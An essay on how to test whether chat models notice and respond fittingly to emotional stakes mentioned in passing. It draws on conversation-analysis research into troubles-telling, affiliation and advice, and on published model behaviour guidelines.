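# Evaluating whether language models recognise emotional stakes in ordinary conversation

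## What emotional stakes are and how conversation analysis studies them

People often ask chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, practical questions, and some mention in passing that something has gone wrong in their lives. Evaluators test whether a model recognises emotional stakes by checking whether its replies take suitable account of such mentions. They can draw on tests of empathy and emotional intelligence that AI researchers have built for language models, and on conversation analysis (CA). Conversation analysts, many of them sociologists and linguists, have spent some sixty years studying how people organise talk, using recordings and detailed transcripts of real interaction.

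Suppose someone types, "How do I cancel a repeat order of dog food?" Now suppose the message also includes, "We had to put Biscuit down on Tuesday." The steps for cancelling are the same in both cases. A good reply to the first message gives those steps and might add that the shop can pause the order or switch it to another brand. A good reply to the second gives the same steps, leaves out the other brands and says something short about the dog, probably before the steps. A breezy "Happy to help!" would go unnoticed in the first reply but grate in the second. Condolences would puzzle a customer who was cancelling only because they had found cheaper dog food.

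Two messages like these form a matched pair because they make the same request and differ only in whether emotional stakes are present. With enough pairs, a tester can work out a model's hit rate, which is the share of messages with stakes that it acknowledges, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of messages without stakes that it treats as having them. Either rate alone doesn't mean much, since a model that opened every reply with condolences would have a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

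### Stakes, emotions, crises and warmth

Emotional stakes are what a matter means for the speaker's feelings or life, whether or not the speaker names an emotion, and Biscuit's owner names none. The stakes can also be happy. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who has just heard from law schools and is thrilled. It marks as a violation a reply that congratulates the user and then asks whether they feel ready for all the work.

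Situational appropriateness is how well a reply fits what the other person is doing at that point in the conversation. A model can recognise the emotional stakes and still reply inappropriately, for instance by writing four paragraphs about grief to someone who wanted to find a cancel button.

Neither idea is the same as naming an emotion correctly. When asked what Biscuit's owner feels, a model may correctly answer "sadness" and still recommend a puppy formula in its next reply. The owner may also feel relief after a long illness, or not much yet, and a brief "I'm sorry about Biscuit" is fitting in either case. A reply has to suit what has happened to the person, and it can do that without establishing what the person feels.

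Detecting a crisis is a different task, and developers have put a good deal of work into it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise signs of distress more reliably and guide people toward real-world support. It reports that this work reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. That is a large change on a serious problem, but an evaluator can learn little from it about how a model would handle the dog-food message, because Biscuit's owner shows no sign of being in danger and has no use for a helpline number. A model could respond very well to distress and still be clumsy here, and one that is tactful about small losses could be unreliable in an emergency.

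OpenAI's 2025 examples include a user who is dreading Monday on a Sunday night. OpenAI rejects one reply as hyperbolic. The reply is cheerful, with an epic breakfast, hype songs, a coffee emoji and an assurance that the user has "totally got this". This kind of warmth is in the wording, so a human rater or an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' replies) could score it highly without reading the user's message. A test is measuring tone if the score would stay the same after someone swapped the user's message for another one.

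### How conversation analysts work

The sociologist John Heritage, in *Conversation Analysis*, traces conversation analysis to lectures that Harvey Sacks began giving at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1964. When Sacks died in 1975, there were fewer than twenty papers in the field. The field expanded from the 1980s on, and work that had started entirely in English spread to dozens of languages.

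Sacks objected to how other scholars of language invented sentences, imagined contexts for them and analysed the results. An invented example can only contain what its audience will accept as reasonable, and Sacks thought that studying real talk closely revealed things nobody would have dared to make up. Recordings also let other people check the analysis. The same objection applies to evaluators who invent the messages in their tests.

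Analysts transcribe the recordings in far more detail than a court reporter would. They mark where speakers overlap, time silences to a tenth of a second, and note quiet speech and laughter inside words. This detail is useful because small features of a reply can change how it is understood. In one recording that Heritage discusses, a man called Edgerton offers to do some shopping for a family coping with an injury. After seven tenths of a second, Michael, on the other end, answers "Well that's most kind Edgerton", and goes on to decline because there are still two boys at home. Heritage argues that the "well" is critical, since without it the thanks could have been taken as accepting the offer.

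Conversation analysts mainly study what each speaker is doing with their talk. Heritage borrows an example from Wilson in which A tells B, "Someone just vandalized my car." A may be complaining, asking for help, or explaining why they are late or never turned up. B has to decide which on the spot in order to answer, and the answer shows how B took the remark. B treats it as a complaint by expressing sympathy, as a request by offering a lift, or as an excuse by saying "don't worry, we've only just started."

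The speaker could be equally furious in all three cases, so an emotion label would not help B choose. Heritage reports that the sociologists who shaped the field, including Harold Garfinkel and Erving Goffman, held that private states of mind could not explain how people make sense of each other. Analysts therefore study what people say and do in public, because that is how people make sense of each other.

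The most important working rule for evaluation is that the next turn shows how its speaker understood the previous one. Heritage illustrates this with a recording of a community nurse visiting a couple whose new baby is chewing on something. The nurse remarks, "He's enjoying that, isn't he," and the father quietly agrees. The mother answers that the baby isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. She heard a possible criticism of her feeding, while the father heard small talk. Heritage suggests that the difference probably reflects who does most of the childcare. The nurse can see both understandings from the replies and could correct either one. An analyst can also see them in the recording, without access to what the parents were thinking.

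The rule is useful to a tester because a reply to the message about Biscuit is a next turn, and the tester can check whether it displays some understanding of the message. Whether this reasoning carries over fully to typed exchanges with a machine is a harder question. Even among humans, the rule covers only the understanding that a speaker displays, and a listener may take in bad news and say nothing about it. Likewise, a model that replies with only the cancellation steps may have processed the sentence about the dog internally, but the owner can judge only from the reply.

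A sequence is what analysts call a run of turns in which each turn responds to the one before and limits what fits next. The tightest kind is the adjacency pair, such as a question and its answer or a greeting and its return. The first half strongly obliges the other person to produce the second. If the second half does not come, people notice. They may repeat the question, complain, or attribute the silence to inattention, rudeness or hostility. Heritage calls these gaps "noticeable absences".

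Noticeable absences can help turn the findings of conversation analysis into criteria for a good reply. Conversation analysts usually describe talk without rating it, but the participants do some of the judging themselves. When people regularly treat a certain response as missing, an evaluator has a reason to expect it beyond personal taste in manners.

It is less clear how far that reason applies to a loss mentioned beside a request. Heritage notes that actions constrain what follows to different degrees. The question about cancelling calls for an answer. The sentence about Biscuit may also call for a response, or it may only explain the cancellation, much as the vandalised car explains a late arrival, and the owner would be content with the steps. A designer who counts every missing acknowledgement as a failure is assuming that such sentences always call for a response, and ought to have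 recordings of comparable moments to justify that.

How a listener is expected to respond depends largely on the wider activity. The dog-food message belongs mainly to a service encounter, which is talk organised around getting a problem solved or a request met. Had the owner written at length about Biscuit's last week and asked for nothing, the message would have been closer to a troubles-telling, in which a person reports a personal difficulty and expects the listener to attend to the person as well as the problem. Troubles-tellings have recognisable stages, and people can leave them by stepwise transition, moving gradually to another topic through connected matters. Many messages to chat models seem to mix the two activities, which is a large part of why they are hard to answer well.

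### Going along with the talk and siding with the speaker

Conversation analysis distinguishes alignment from affiliation. Alignment, which here is unrelated to AI alignment, means going along with the activity under way, for example by listening while someone tells a story. Affiliation means supporting the speaker's stance or feeling about what they are telling. A reply can align without affiliating.

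*Being right vs. getting it right* (Franzen, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorded case of alignment without affiliation. The case comes from psychotherapy, but the distinction doesn't depend on that setting. Early in a second session, the therapist abruptly tells the patient that he has to say something, and brings up the tape recorder. The patient answers with continuers, small "mm-hm" sounds that hand the turn back to the other speaker, in a slightly questioning tone. He explains that the machine is behind the flowerpot. "Cute," she replies, with some irony. She aligned with him, because her continuers let him carry on with what he was doing. But they gave no clear support to his feeling about the subject, which the analysts read as a sign of disaffiliation.

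The effect of a listening response depends on when it comes, so no list of approved phrases can capture it. Franzen and colleagues note that a nod in the middle of a story can affiliate, while a mere nod once the story is over can come across as cold. By then the teller wants more than that, such as a comment on what happened or a similar story in return.

In the pet shop example, a reply that gives only the correct cancellation steps aligns with the request but does not affiliate. A long, tender reply without the steps affiliates but fails to align, and may well be more annoying.

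Affiliation also carries a risk, because supporting someone's stance can shade into endorsing their judgement. Conversation analysts can set this problem aside, but developers have to deal with it. One example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec concerns a teenager whose parents grounded them for coming home fifteen minutes late. OpenAI approves of a reply that acknowledges the punishment feels harsh and asks how to make the time indoors more bearable. It rejects a lecture on responsibility, and it also rejects a reply that sides with the teenager against the parents and suggests sneaking out of the window next time. A scoring scheme that rewarded only affiliation would rank this last reply first, because it affiliates more strongly than the others.

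### What developers ask of their models

It is hard to tell from usage statistics how often people send messages like these, because the emotional stakes are not the topic of the message. A count that sorts conversations by topic would put the one from Biscuit's owner under shopping. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 of systems that interact with hundreds of millions of people, and with that many users, even a rare kind of message is sent often.

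Developers have also said publicly that they want models to handle such moments well, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes examples. In one, a user writes that their father died last year, that they are still having a hard time, and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. OpenAI endorses a reply that offers condolences and treats lingering grief as natural. The reply then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or a project in the father's memory, and ends with an offer to listen. In another example, a user writes, "I'm feeling a bit sad today, how are you doing?" OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model pretends to have been sad too. It also rejects one in which the model says it has no feelings but can answer questions, calling that reply "Not natural or empathetic".

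These examples are of limited use to a tester. In both, the feeling is the main subject of the message, so a model hardly has to notice anything. The bad reply tells the bereaved user that their friends probably are tired of hearing about the loss, and that they can either dwell on it or move on. Almost any current model would avoid writing that, so the example does little to help a tester separate good replies from mediocre ones. The endorsed reply is also questionable. A conversation analyst would ask what the user was doing by mentioning the tired friends. If the user was looking for someone who was still willing to listen, a list of other outlets is an odd first response.

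The same document is also relevant to false alarms. OpenAI told its models not to make unsolicited personal comments. For example, if a pupil asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, it would be presumptuous to remark on the television. It would presumably be similarly presumptuous for a model to routinely assume that people cancelling subscriptions are heartbroken.

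OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anyone who uses the 2025 examples as a standard should therefore give their date.

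Opinions differ on how much the change matters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, but regretted the loss of "kindness" and of a section on loving humanity, which he says were never matters of style. He also complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so are little help with hard cases. The older example about the bereaved user has much the same weakness.

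The new guidance on context may matter more to evaluators than the missing words. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI now tells the model how to use past chats and memories. Someone who mentioned Biscuit's death last week may ask plainly today how to cancel the dog food. Nothing in that message shows the emotional stakes, so a test made of single messages will miss them. Constantin also reports that most of the rules remain defaults that developers and users can change. A shop may have told its assistant to be brief, so testers need to know what instructions a model had before they count a curt reply as a failure.

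Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has taken a different approach. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Character is harder to check against a single reply than a rule is. But a tester can do little with the rule "follow relevant social norms" without knowing what the norms are when, for example, a customer mentions that their dog has died while asking for a cancellation. That is an empirical question, and recordings of people talking to each other are a sensible place to look.

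## How people tell a trouble and how listeners respond

The sociologist Gail Jefferson, a pioneer of conversation analysis, worked with John Lee at the University of Manchester on recordings of ordinary conversations in which people told family and friends about burglaries, failed exams, money worries, difficult marriages and, in one case, a house fire. The resulting papers, reprinted in Jefferson's *Talking About Troubles in Conversation* (2015), describe what tellers do and what they seem to want from listeners.

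Jefferson (1988), in *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, proposed that a troubles-telling typically has six stages. In the approach, one person asks after the other or notices something, and the other hints that something is wrong. In the arrival, the teller announces the trouble, often in a sentence, and the listener shows that they are ready to hear about it. In the delivery, the teller describes what happened and the listener responds with feeling. This is usually where the two are closest. In the work-up, they discuss what caused the trouble, who else has had it, and what might help. In the close implicature, they make remarks that make an ending likely, such as "it'll sort itself out" or a joke about the trouble. In the exit, they move to another subject or end the call.

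Real conversations follow this order loosely. Jefferson called the sequence a "candidate", found it well formed in some conversations and distorted in others, and described the whole as "vaguely orderly". She considered whether long stretches of talk only ever have a rough order, or whether they have a tight design that various local circumstances keep disrupting.

A tester should not mark down a reply because a stage is missing. The stages are more useful for working out which stage a message has reached. Someone who writes "We had to put Biscuit down on Tuesday" in the middle of a request has skipped the approach and gone straight to the arrival, and may not want to go any further. Someone who writes "it's been a bit of a week" is still at the approach, and the other party's response will help determine whether they tell the trouble at all.

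### Signs that a trouble is on the way

The answer to "how are you" can be an early sign of a trouble. The routine answer is "Fine. How are you". Beach, in *Phone Openings, "Gendered" Talk, and Conversations About Illness*, lists some departures from it, such as pausing first, not returning the question, or saying something like "pretty good I guess". Jefferson (1980), in *On “trouble-premonitory” response to inquiry*, called such answers "trouble-premonitory", meaning that they warn of a trouble without announcing it.

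Beach's example is the first of 57 phone calls in which a family talks about the mother's cancer, over thirteen months from diagnosis to death. The father has the biopsy results. He hints during a long opening that the news is bad, but does not deliver it until the son asks, "What's up." Beach argues that the father's reluctance lets the two of them settle whether to talk about the trouble at all, and whose trouble it is. It also requires the son to recognise the hints.

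When a chat model asks "How's your day going?", a user might answer, "Oh, you know, surviving. Can you check this cover letter?" Text lacks the pauses and tone of voice that could help clarify the answer, and many people say "surviving" on an ordinary day. The reply "Sounds like a long day. I've checked the letter and changed two things" lets the user say more or get on with the application, whereas "What's wrong?" is much more direct than the user's hint.

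Another sign is a vague summary. Jefferson (1985), in *On the interactional unpackaging of a 'gloss'*, uses the word "gloss" for a description that covers over something the speaker has not told. A gloss usually sounds adequate at first, and it comes to light only if the listener does something that brings out the rest. In one call, a wife tells her husband that she hasn't gone to work because she got a bad stomach ache, "so I lay down", and the next thing she knew it was eleven o'clock. When he later asks whether she had been on the couch or in the bedroom, she says she was in the bedroom, sleeping. Jefferson points out that someone on the couch may still mean to go to work, while someone who has gone back to bed has given up on it. The husband got this detail by questioning her, which is one way to find out more but not a good model for a sympathetic listener.

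Listeners can also draw out the rest of a trouble by making it easier to tell. In Jefferson's clearest case, a boy called Thomas found himself alone at home and rang friends of his mother, Jessie, to ask where she was. Two of them later raised the matter with her. One of them, Vera, began with "Where did you get to last night?" Jessie defended herself in great detail, even mentioning the butter she had stopped to buy. She said she had come home to find Thomas in tears and did not know why. Vera said little more than "Oh dear" in reply.

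Ida, the other friend, told Jessie that she had asked Thomas on the phone if he was all right, and had wondered whether he had done something and was frightened to say. Before Ida had quite finished, Jessie said that two police cars had stopped outside and that perhaps Thomas had thought she'd had an accident. Thomas's father had died about eighteen months earlier. Ida immediately made the connection, saying Thomas thought Jessie was going to go as well.

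An analyst who had only Vera's call would have concluded that the boy was inexplicably upset. Jefferson suggests that Jessie may have been able to tell Ida the fuller version at that point, and perhaps only then, because Ida had first offered her own diagnosis. But two phone calls are not enough to rule out that Jessie simply trusted Ida more. Both friends immediately refused when Jessie asked them to help establish what time she had been out, but they differed in the interest they took in the boy's distress.

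Ida's guess may have helped partly because it was so ordinary. Jefferson notes that people seldom report a catastrophic first thought without some preparation. The Secret Service agent driving President Kennedy's car in Dallas reported a harmless first thought, testifying that he took the first shot for a motorcycle backfiring. Witnesses who did think the worst at once tend to present the thought as having come unbidden, and Jessie does something similar with "The only thing I could think of". A user might send a chat model a message that includes the harmless thought and leaves out the frightening one: "My daughter's an hour late and I'm sure her phone's just died. When's the last 61 bus?" A reply can give the time of the bus and add that waiting like this is horrible, without naming what the parent fears.

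A listener can also discourage a speaker from expanding on a vague summary of a trouble. In another of Jefferson's recordings, two friends are discussing their afternoon's bridge by phone. One of them blames her poor bidding on having had "so much on my mind" for two or three months now. She says that if she could get things settled, she could start to think about what she was doing. Her friend Claire says "yeah", and then that everybody had a good time that day. About seventeen minutes later, the woman says that the game did take her mind off it a little bit, and Claire turns to somebody else's bidding. Jefferson thinks Claire may have been trying to stop her from saying more, though a bridge enthusiast might have said much the same things without that purpose.

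The same thing can happen in writing, as when a user tells a model, "Sorry these notes are such a mess, I've had a lot on my mind. Can you turn them into minutes?" A model that simply produces the minutes passes over the brief mention of trouble, but it would be harsh to call that an error, since the sentence also works as an apology. Replying "No need to apologise, it sounds like you've had plenty to deal with" acknowledges the trouble and lets the writer decide whether to say more. If the model asks what has been going on before it starts on the notes, the writer has to either explain or refuse, and still has no minutes.

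People telling a trouble also laugh, but their listeners routinely do not. Friends chatting about something pleasant often treat a laugh as an invitation to join in. Jefferson (1984), in *On the organization of laughter in talk about troubles*, examined when a listener can appropriately laugh at a teller's trouble. The teller laughs to show that they are bearing up, and the listener stays serious to show that they still take the trouble seriously. The bridge player also laughs as she talks about starting to think what she is doing.

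Mild wording can have much the same effect as a laugh. In one call in Jefferson's 1985 paper, a woman named Emma tells her sister Lottie that "he" has packed his clothes and gone, and won't even be down for Thanksgiving. After a silence of more than two seconds she adds, "Isn't this ridiculous". Jefferson observes that people often use "ridiculous" stoically, about things that are a lot worse than that. When Lottie finally says "He's crazy", Emma drops the stoicism and says she can't do anything right.

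A message of this kind to a chat model might read, "Failed my driving test for the fourth time haha, me and the examiner are basically family now. How soon can I rebook?" A reply that jokes about Christmas cards from the examiner responds to the joke but not to the failure. A solemn paragraph about resilience would be worse. "Ugh, four is a slog" followed by the waiting period for rebooking seems about right. But people type "haha" for many reasons, and some do want the other side to laugh, so a tester should be slow to treat a light reply as a mistake.

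### How far a listener enters into the experience

In *Territories of knowledge, territories of experience* (2011), Heritage examines what he calls "empathic moments", when one person reports a strong first-hand experience and the other has some moral obligation to respond with feeling. This is difficult because only the teller lived through the experience. Suppose a friend says, "I dropped my wedding ring down a drain and just stood there watching the water." Heritage distinguishes five kinds of response, and the following table gives an example of each for this case.

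| Kind of response | Example | What the listener does |
|---|---|---|
| Side question | "Which street was it?" | Asks about something next to the experience and puts off responding to it |
| Parallel account | "I lost my gran's earring once. I still look for it." | Offers a similar experience of their own |
| Conditional assessment | "That would make me feel sick." | Imagines the feeling without claiming to have had it |
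| Observer's response | "I can just see you standing there." | Takes the position of a witness |
| Response cry | "Oh no!" | Reacts as if to the event itself |

The table orders responses by how far the listener enters into the teller's experience, from least to most. The principle behind this order, as Guxholli, Voutilainen and Peräkylä (2021) summarise it in *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance*, is that a response affiliates more strongly the better it conveys that the listener is tuning in to the experience. Helping to put the experience into words is one way to convey this.

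Sorting responses by type is a helpful guide but a poor scoring scale, because responses of the same type can differ greatly in how much they support the teller. Couper-Kuhlen's *Exploring affiliation in the reception of conversational complaint stories* describes a student, Jessica, whose boyfriend hung up on her before they had said goodbye. She acts out her outrage to her two flatmates, and one of them asks, "did you call him back?" The question is about the phone call and doesn't address Jessica's feelings about it. König (2026), in *Telling*, reproduces a story that ends with a similar question. Lan's dog got out of the gate and a neighbour shouted at Lan about it. Gio asks, in ruder words, whether Lan told the neighbour to get lost. Both listeners ask what the teller did next, but Gio's question also takes Lan's side.

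Parallel accounts are even harder to classify. In a very long call between Emma and Lottie, Lottie keeps mentioning that she and a friend swam naked on a recent visit. The first time, Emma laughs, but at how late they stayed up, and then talks about the moonlight and the wind. Lottie drops the subject. When it comes up again almost forty minutes later, Emma tells a story about slipping off her own bathing suit in the Colorado River. She calls it a thrill, and Lottie doesn't respond. Then Emma says that she has always liked to swim in the nude. Before she finishes the sentence, Lottie says "me too", and goes on to the more embarrassing part of the visit, which she had been holding back. Emma laughs and says that she can see "you two kids".

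Jefferson treats this last remark, an observer's response, as second best to another "me too". Heritage ranks them the other way round. The two may not conflict, since Lottie was telling a slightly naughty secret rather than a trouble. A listener who admits to the same thing makes a secret safer to tell, but this doesn't apply to someone who has lost a ring, because they have nothing to admit.

The same call contains a parallel account that goes badly. This time Emma has the trouble, a nail complaint that Lottie has in a milder form, and Lottie is mainly interested in an ointment for it. Emma tries to draw her closer by saying "Isn't this funny you and I would have it". After a pause, Lottie starts to answer, "Isn't that funny we were in a", and falters. Emma evidently hears this as the sympathy she has been waiting for, because she pours out how sick her toenails look and how she sat outside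 that day wondering if she was dying. Lottie waits for her to stop, then restarts her sentence. "We" turns out to mean Lottie and her friend, who had been somewhere with about ten people who all had the same complaint.

Emma's river story returned to what Lottie kept mentioning and gave her a reason to say more. Lottie's mention of ten fellow sufferers replaced what Emma had just said. A parallel account can have either effect, so a tester has to check whether it helps the teller continue or displaces their trouble. Professionals seem to avoid the risk of displacing it. Guxholli and colleagues cite research on healthcare consultations in which most professionals showed no affiliation when patients told them about troubles. Those who did concentrated on the patient's experience and did not disclose their own. A language model has no such experience of its own, so it would do well to concentrate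 on the user's.

Listeners who try to put the teller's feelings into words risk claiming to know too much. Ford, Hepburn and Parry, in *What do displays of empathy do in palliative care consultations?*, studied 37 recorded consultations at a British hospice. One doctor tells a patient that his breathing has improved. When he doubts this, she says, "I guess what's frustrating is" that maybe they won't get it as good as he would like. The researchers take "I guess" and "maybe" as signs that she knows she is trespassing, since the patient has rights over his own experience that she does not. Another patient has complained that a hospital doctor told her to exercise, as though she were exaggerating her illness. Her hospice doctor gives the same advice but says, without hedging, "I know that's hard". The researchers suggest the hospice doctor claims more here because she is also making up for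 the other doctor's lack of understanding. Hospices are a special setting, but listeners elsewhere also have to choose between "that sounds hard" and "I know that's hard".

### Why a short reply can be the fitting one

A brief response such as "That's a shame" may sound like something the listener would say about anything, but a fuller one needs more content, such as the listener's memories, opinions or guesses about the teller's feelings. The teller isn't talking while the listener provides it.

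Couper-Kuhlen compares how listeners respond to two stories. Lesley tells her friend Joyce on the phone that a man they both know greeted her at a vicarage sale with the words "still trying to buy something for nothing". Joyce draws a sharp breath, says "Oh, Lesley", and then calls him dreadful and an awful man. Lesley soon ends the story. Jessica tells her flatmates a story about a phone call in which someone hung up, and they respond too weakly, with a subdued "oh" and "mm" when she reaches the point. She explains how people normally end phone calls, acts out the hanging-up again and adds a further episode. Her telling takes nearly twice as long as Lesley's, and about ten minutes afterwards she complains to her flatmates about how they behaved.

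Couper-Kuhlen judges a response mainly by what the teller does next, which limits the influence of the analyst's own taste. Across 36 strong displays of feeling in fifteen British and American complaint stories, the responses that came across as supportive included claims to understand, matching criticism of the culprit and justifications on the teller's behalf. Factual questions, minimal responses and silence came across as unsupportive. The stories are about anger, and people may want something different when they are sad. A tester who scores a single reply also has no next turn from the teller, which was Couper-Kuhlen's main evidence. Buchholz (2014), in *Patterns of empathy as embodied practice in clinical conversation*, argues more broadly that two people produce empathy together, and on that view a single reply can only be part of it.

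A minimal response is a very short one, such as "mm", "oh" or a nod, that shows someone is listening. Minimal responses did badly at the high points of complaint stories, though a nod in mid-story can still be supportive. But short responses can work well at the emotional centre of a troubles-telling. In one of Jefferson's examples, a woman says that when she lies down or gets up it feels as if the flesh is pulling off her bones. The listener says "How awful", and the woman immediately adds that she had been in such excruciating pain that she didn't know what to do. Jefferson gives five such cases, with responses as small as "Eoh" and "Jesus". In each, the teller moves at once from reporting the trouble to expressing feelings about it, or to a more intimate tone. Jefferson collected the cases as examples of this moment, so they show that a response of one or two words can be enough, but not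 how often it is.

The listener who says "How awful" judges the pain and then lets the teller continue. Claire's "yeah" in the bridge call is even shorter, but it doesn't judge anything, and the subject then changes. Jefferson notes that such acknowledgements are perfectly proper, and that listeners also tend to switch from one acknowledgement to another just before they change the subject.

A listener's voice can affect how much a speaker discloses. *Doing respectful closeness* (Todd-Kvam, Kruse and Gausel, 2026) analyses research interviews with young people who had committed sexual offences, a setting where the interviewer wants to hear more but can't approve of what they hear. In the most successful interview, the interviewer's varied small sounds helped a young man disclose what he had done. In another, a prisoner offered several tentative explanations and got the same flat "mm" each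 time. The researchers interpreted the repetition as a refusal to join in his reasoning, and his disclosure stalled.

Couper-Kuhlen found that response cries depend on the voice even more than other responses do, and that listeners do well to back them up with words. A typed "Oh no" has no pitch, but adding a few words specific to the message, as in "Oh no, your wedding ring," can probably convey some of what the voice would. This short reply is also better than a paragraph on the sentimental value of jewellery, because the ring's owner already knows about that.

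### Two criteria for a test

Uptake means that something in the reply responds to the sign of trouble. A tester can check for it by comparing the model's replies to a matched pair of prompts, which make the same request with and without the sign. Words the model would have written in both cases do not count as uptake.

A user might write, "It's been a rotten few weeks and I can't think straight. Can you turn these notes into minutes?" This reply passes, "Sorry it's been such a rough stretch. Here are the minutes, with the two things you need to decide at the top." A reply that opens with "Happy to help!" and goes straight into the minutes fails. This reply is ambiguous, "Here are the minutes. I've kept them short and put the two decisions first." The model may have shortened the minutes because the user can't think straight, which would be a tactful response to the trouble, or it may shorten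 everyone's minutes. Running the request several times without the mention of trouble would help show which explanation is right, but not whether the user noticed the tact.

The failing reply counts as an error because "a rotten few weeks" is a fairly strong sign of trouble. Ordinary listeners sometimes don't respond to weaker signs, such as "surviving" or "a lot on my mind", so if the model doesn't either, the tester should record this but not count it as an error.

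The other criterion is how directly the reply addresses the teller's experience. Suppose someone writes, "My sister forgot my fortieth. No card, no call, and I ended up ringing her on the Sunday." They ask for nothing, so a reply can only respond to the story. "Ouch. And then you had to be the one to ring" passes because it briefly acknowledges the part that probably stung. "Does she live far away?" fails, and "Did she at least sound sorry?" is ambiguous. The last reply is also a question about the sister, which would put it at the top of Heritage's table, but like Gio's question it takes the teller's side.

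"You must have felt completely abandoned" is more direct than any of these replies, but it is not the best one, because the writer has not mentioned feeling abandoned and may only have been annoyed. The tester should therefore set both a minimum and a maximum level of directness for each message before looking at any replies. For the request about the minutes, half a sentence of sympathy is direct enough.

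Raters will also bring their own expectations. When the father in Beach's recording finally says that the mother's tumour is malignant, the son answers "Okay?" and asks whether that is the one above her kidney. Beach reports that first-time readers of the transcript often find this oddly stoic and expect an "Oh my God!" In Beach's analysis, the father's technical terms hold back a stronger reaction, and the son's question shows that he has been following his mother's illness and shares the concern. Raters who went by first impressions would probably give the son a low score.

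## Choosing between sympathy and practical help

People who hear about a trouble often try to fix it, and people who are telling one often reject the fix. *The rejection of advice* (Jefferson and Lee, 1981) explains this by the kind of conversation they are having. During a troubles-telling, both people focus on the teller and what the teller has been through. Advice makes one of them an adviser and the other someone who needs advice, and it shifts their attention from the teller to the problem. This is how a service encounter works, such as one between a customer and a clerk at a repair counter. A teller who hasn't asked for advice tends to resist it, even if it is good, because accepting it would turn the troubles-telling into a service encounter.

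Accepting advice also means losing some standing. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of “Just [do X]”*, point out that people who describe a trouble know more about it than the listener, but if they take advice, they concede that they know less about the solution. Shaw and Hepburn (2013), in *Managing the moral implications of advice in informal interaction*, found much the same in phone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters. Advice was potentially unwelcome because it implied that the recipient knew less than the adviser and might even be at fault.

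A model can still answer a question. Biscuit's owner asked how to cancel an order, so giving the steps doesn't impose on them. The risk arises when a model gives advice about the trouble itself. Suppose a user writes, "The baby's screamed since two and I'm wrecked. Can you write my boss an email saying I'll be in at eleven?" Writing the email is the help the user asked for. If the model adds five tips for settling a baby, it is giving advice about the trouble, and a parent who has been up since two has probably tried them.

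### Six openings in one phone call

Holmes and colleagues analyse an American phone call between two friends, Katharine and Jenny. Katharine has just received her score in the LSAT, the admission test for law schools. A break in the tape hides the number, but she calls it "very bad", and when Jenny asks "It is bad?" she says so again. An "oh no" would fit here, but after half a second Jenny asks whether Dave has got his score back. It turns out that he isn't taking the test until December. In Heritage's range of responses, Jenny's is a side question, the kind that engages least with the teller's experience.

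Jenny then asks "So you gonna take it again?", phrased to expect a yes. Katharine says no. Jenny asks why not and suggests that it's the hassle. Katharine says she doesn't know, adds that she has stopped crying, and laughs. This is a second, clear opening for sympathy. Jenny asks if she was crying, and Katharine gives her a third opening by answering that she was hysterical, but Jenny says nothing. Katharine tries again, asking whether Jenny knows how much she put into this, and again gets no answer.

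Holmes and colleagues count the question about crying as a missed chance too, which seems a little harsh on Jenny. She doesn't laugh along, and her question lets Katharine say how bad it was. But someone who asks a question like that needs to respond to the answer, and Jenny doesn't.

Katharine now says that she feels better and that the next question is what to do next year. She doesn't think she'll go to law school, at least not right now. She has raised a practical question herself, and Jenny could have helped by asking what else she had in mind. Instead Jenny checks that she is serious and then says, "why don't you try taking it again". Katharine says she doesn't know if she could put herself through it again. This is a fifth opening, but Jenny replies, "Well just study differently this time."

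The rest of the conversation is about logistics. The next test falls on the Saturday before final exams. Jenny tells Katharine to take a later one, and Katharine explains that the rules don't allow it. When Katharine says she doesn't know what she's going to do, Jenny asks what scores people usually need to get into law school.

Jenny's advice is reasonable, since plenty of people retake a test after a bad score. Katharine may have resisted because she wanted a different kind of conversation, as Jefferson and Lee would predict, or because the suggestions didn't fit her timetable, which Jenny hadn't asked about. Both explanations fit the recording, and both may be true.

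### Why "just" makes matters worse

Jenny's "just" is part of a pattern. Holmes and colleagues searched 473 recorded conversations and collected a small number of cases in which someone gives advice, meets resistance, and then advises again in a way that makes the remedy sound easy. The adviser may well mean this kindly, but it leaves the teller with two poor choices. They can accept the advice, which means admitting that they missed a simple answer and that the trouble hardly deserved such a long telling, or they can refuse it and start another round. Katharine had just explained how much effort the test had taken, and Jenny's reply made that effort sound small.

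Holmes and colleagues did not try to count how often this happens, and they acknowledge that "just" may be well received in a service encounter. "Just hold the power button for ten seconds" is a good answer for someone whose laptop has frozen. So a tester can't find the bad replies by searching for "just".

Even Ida, a far better listener than Jenny, used "just" in this way. Holmes and colleagues also analyse her call with Jessie about the boy Thomas, though they call the women Myra and Gwen. Ida worked out that Thomas was afraid of losing his mother too. She told Jessie to be patient with him and said they didn't mind. Jessie replied that it got her down and that she couldn't move. Ida told her to "just" send him round for a couple of hours. Jessie said she never went anywhere, and had missed an evening's typing because she couldn't leave him alone in that state. Later Ida asked for "just"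 a little patience. Jessie said she did try, and Ida conceded that her own advice was easy to give.

Ida's advice failed despite her earlier sympathy, because she was dealing with Thomas's fear when Jessie was by then talking about her own lack of freedom. Ida may have done more good by conceding at the end that patience was hard than by making either suggestion.

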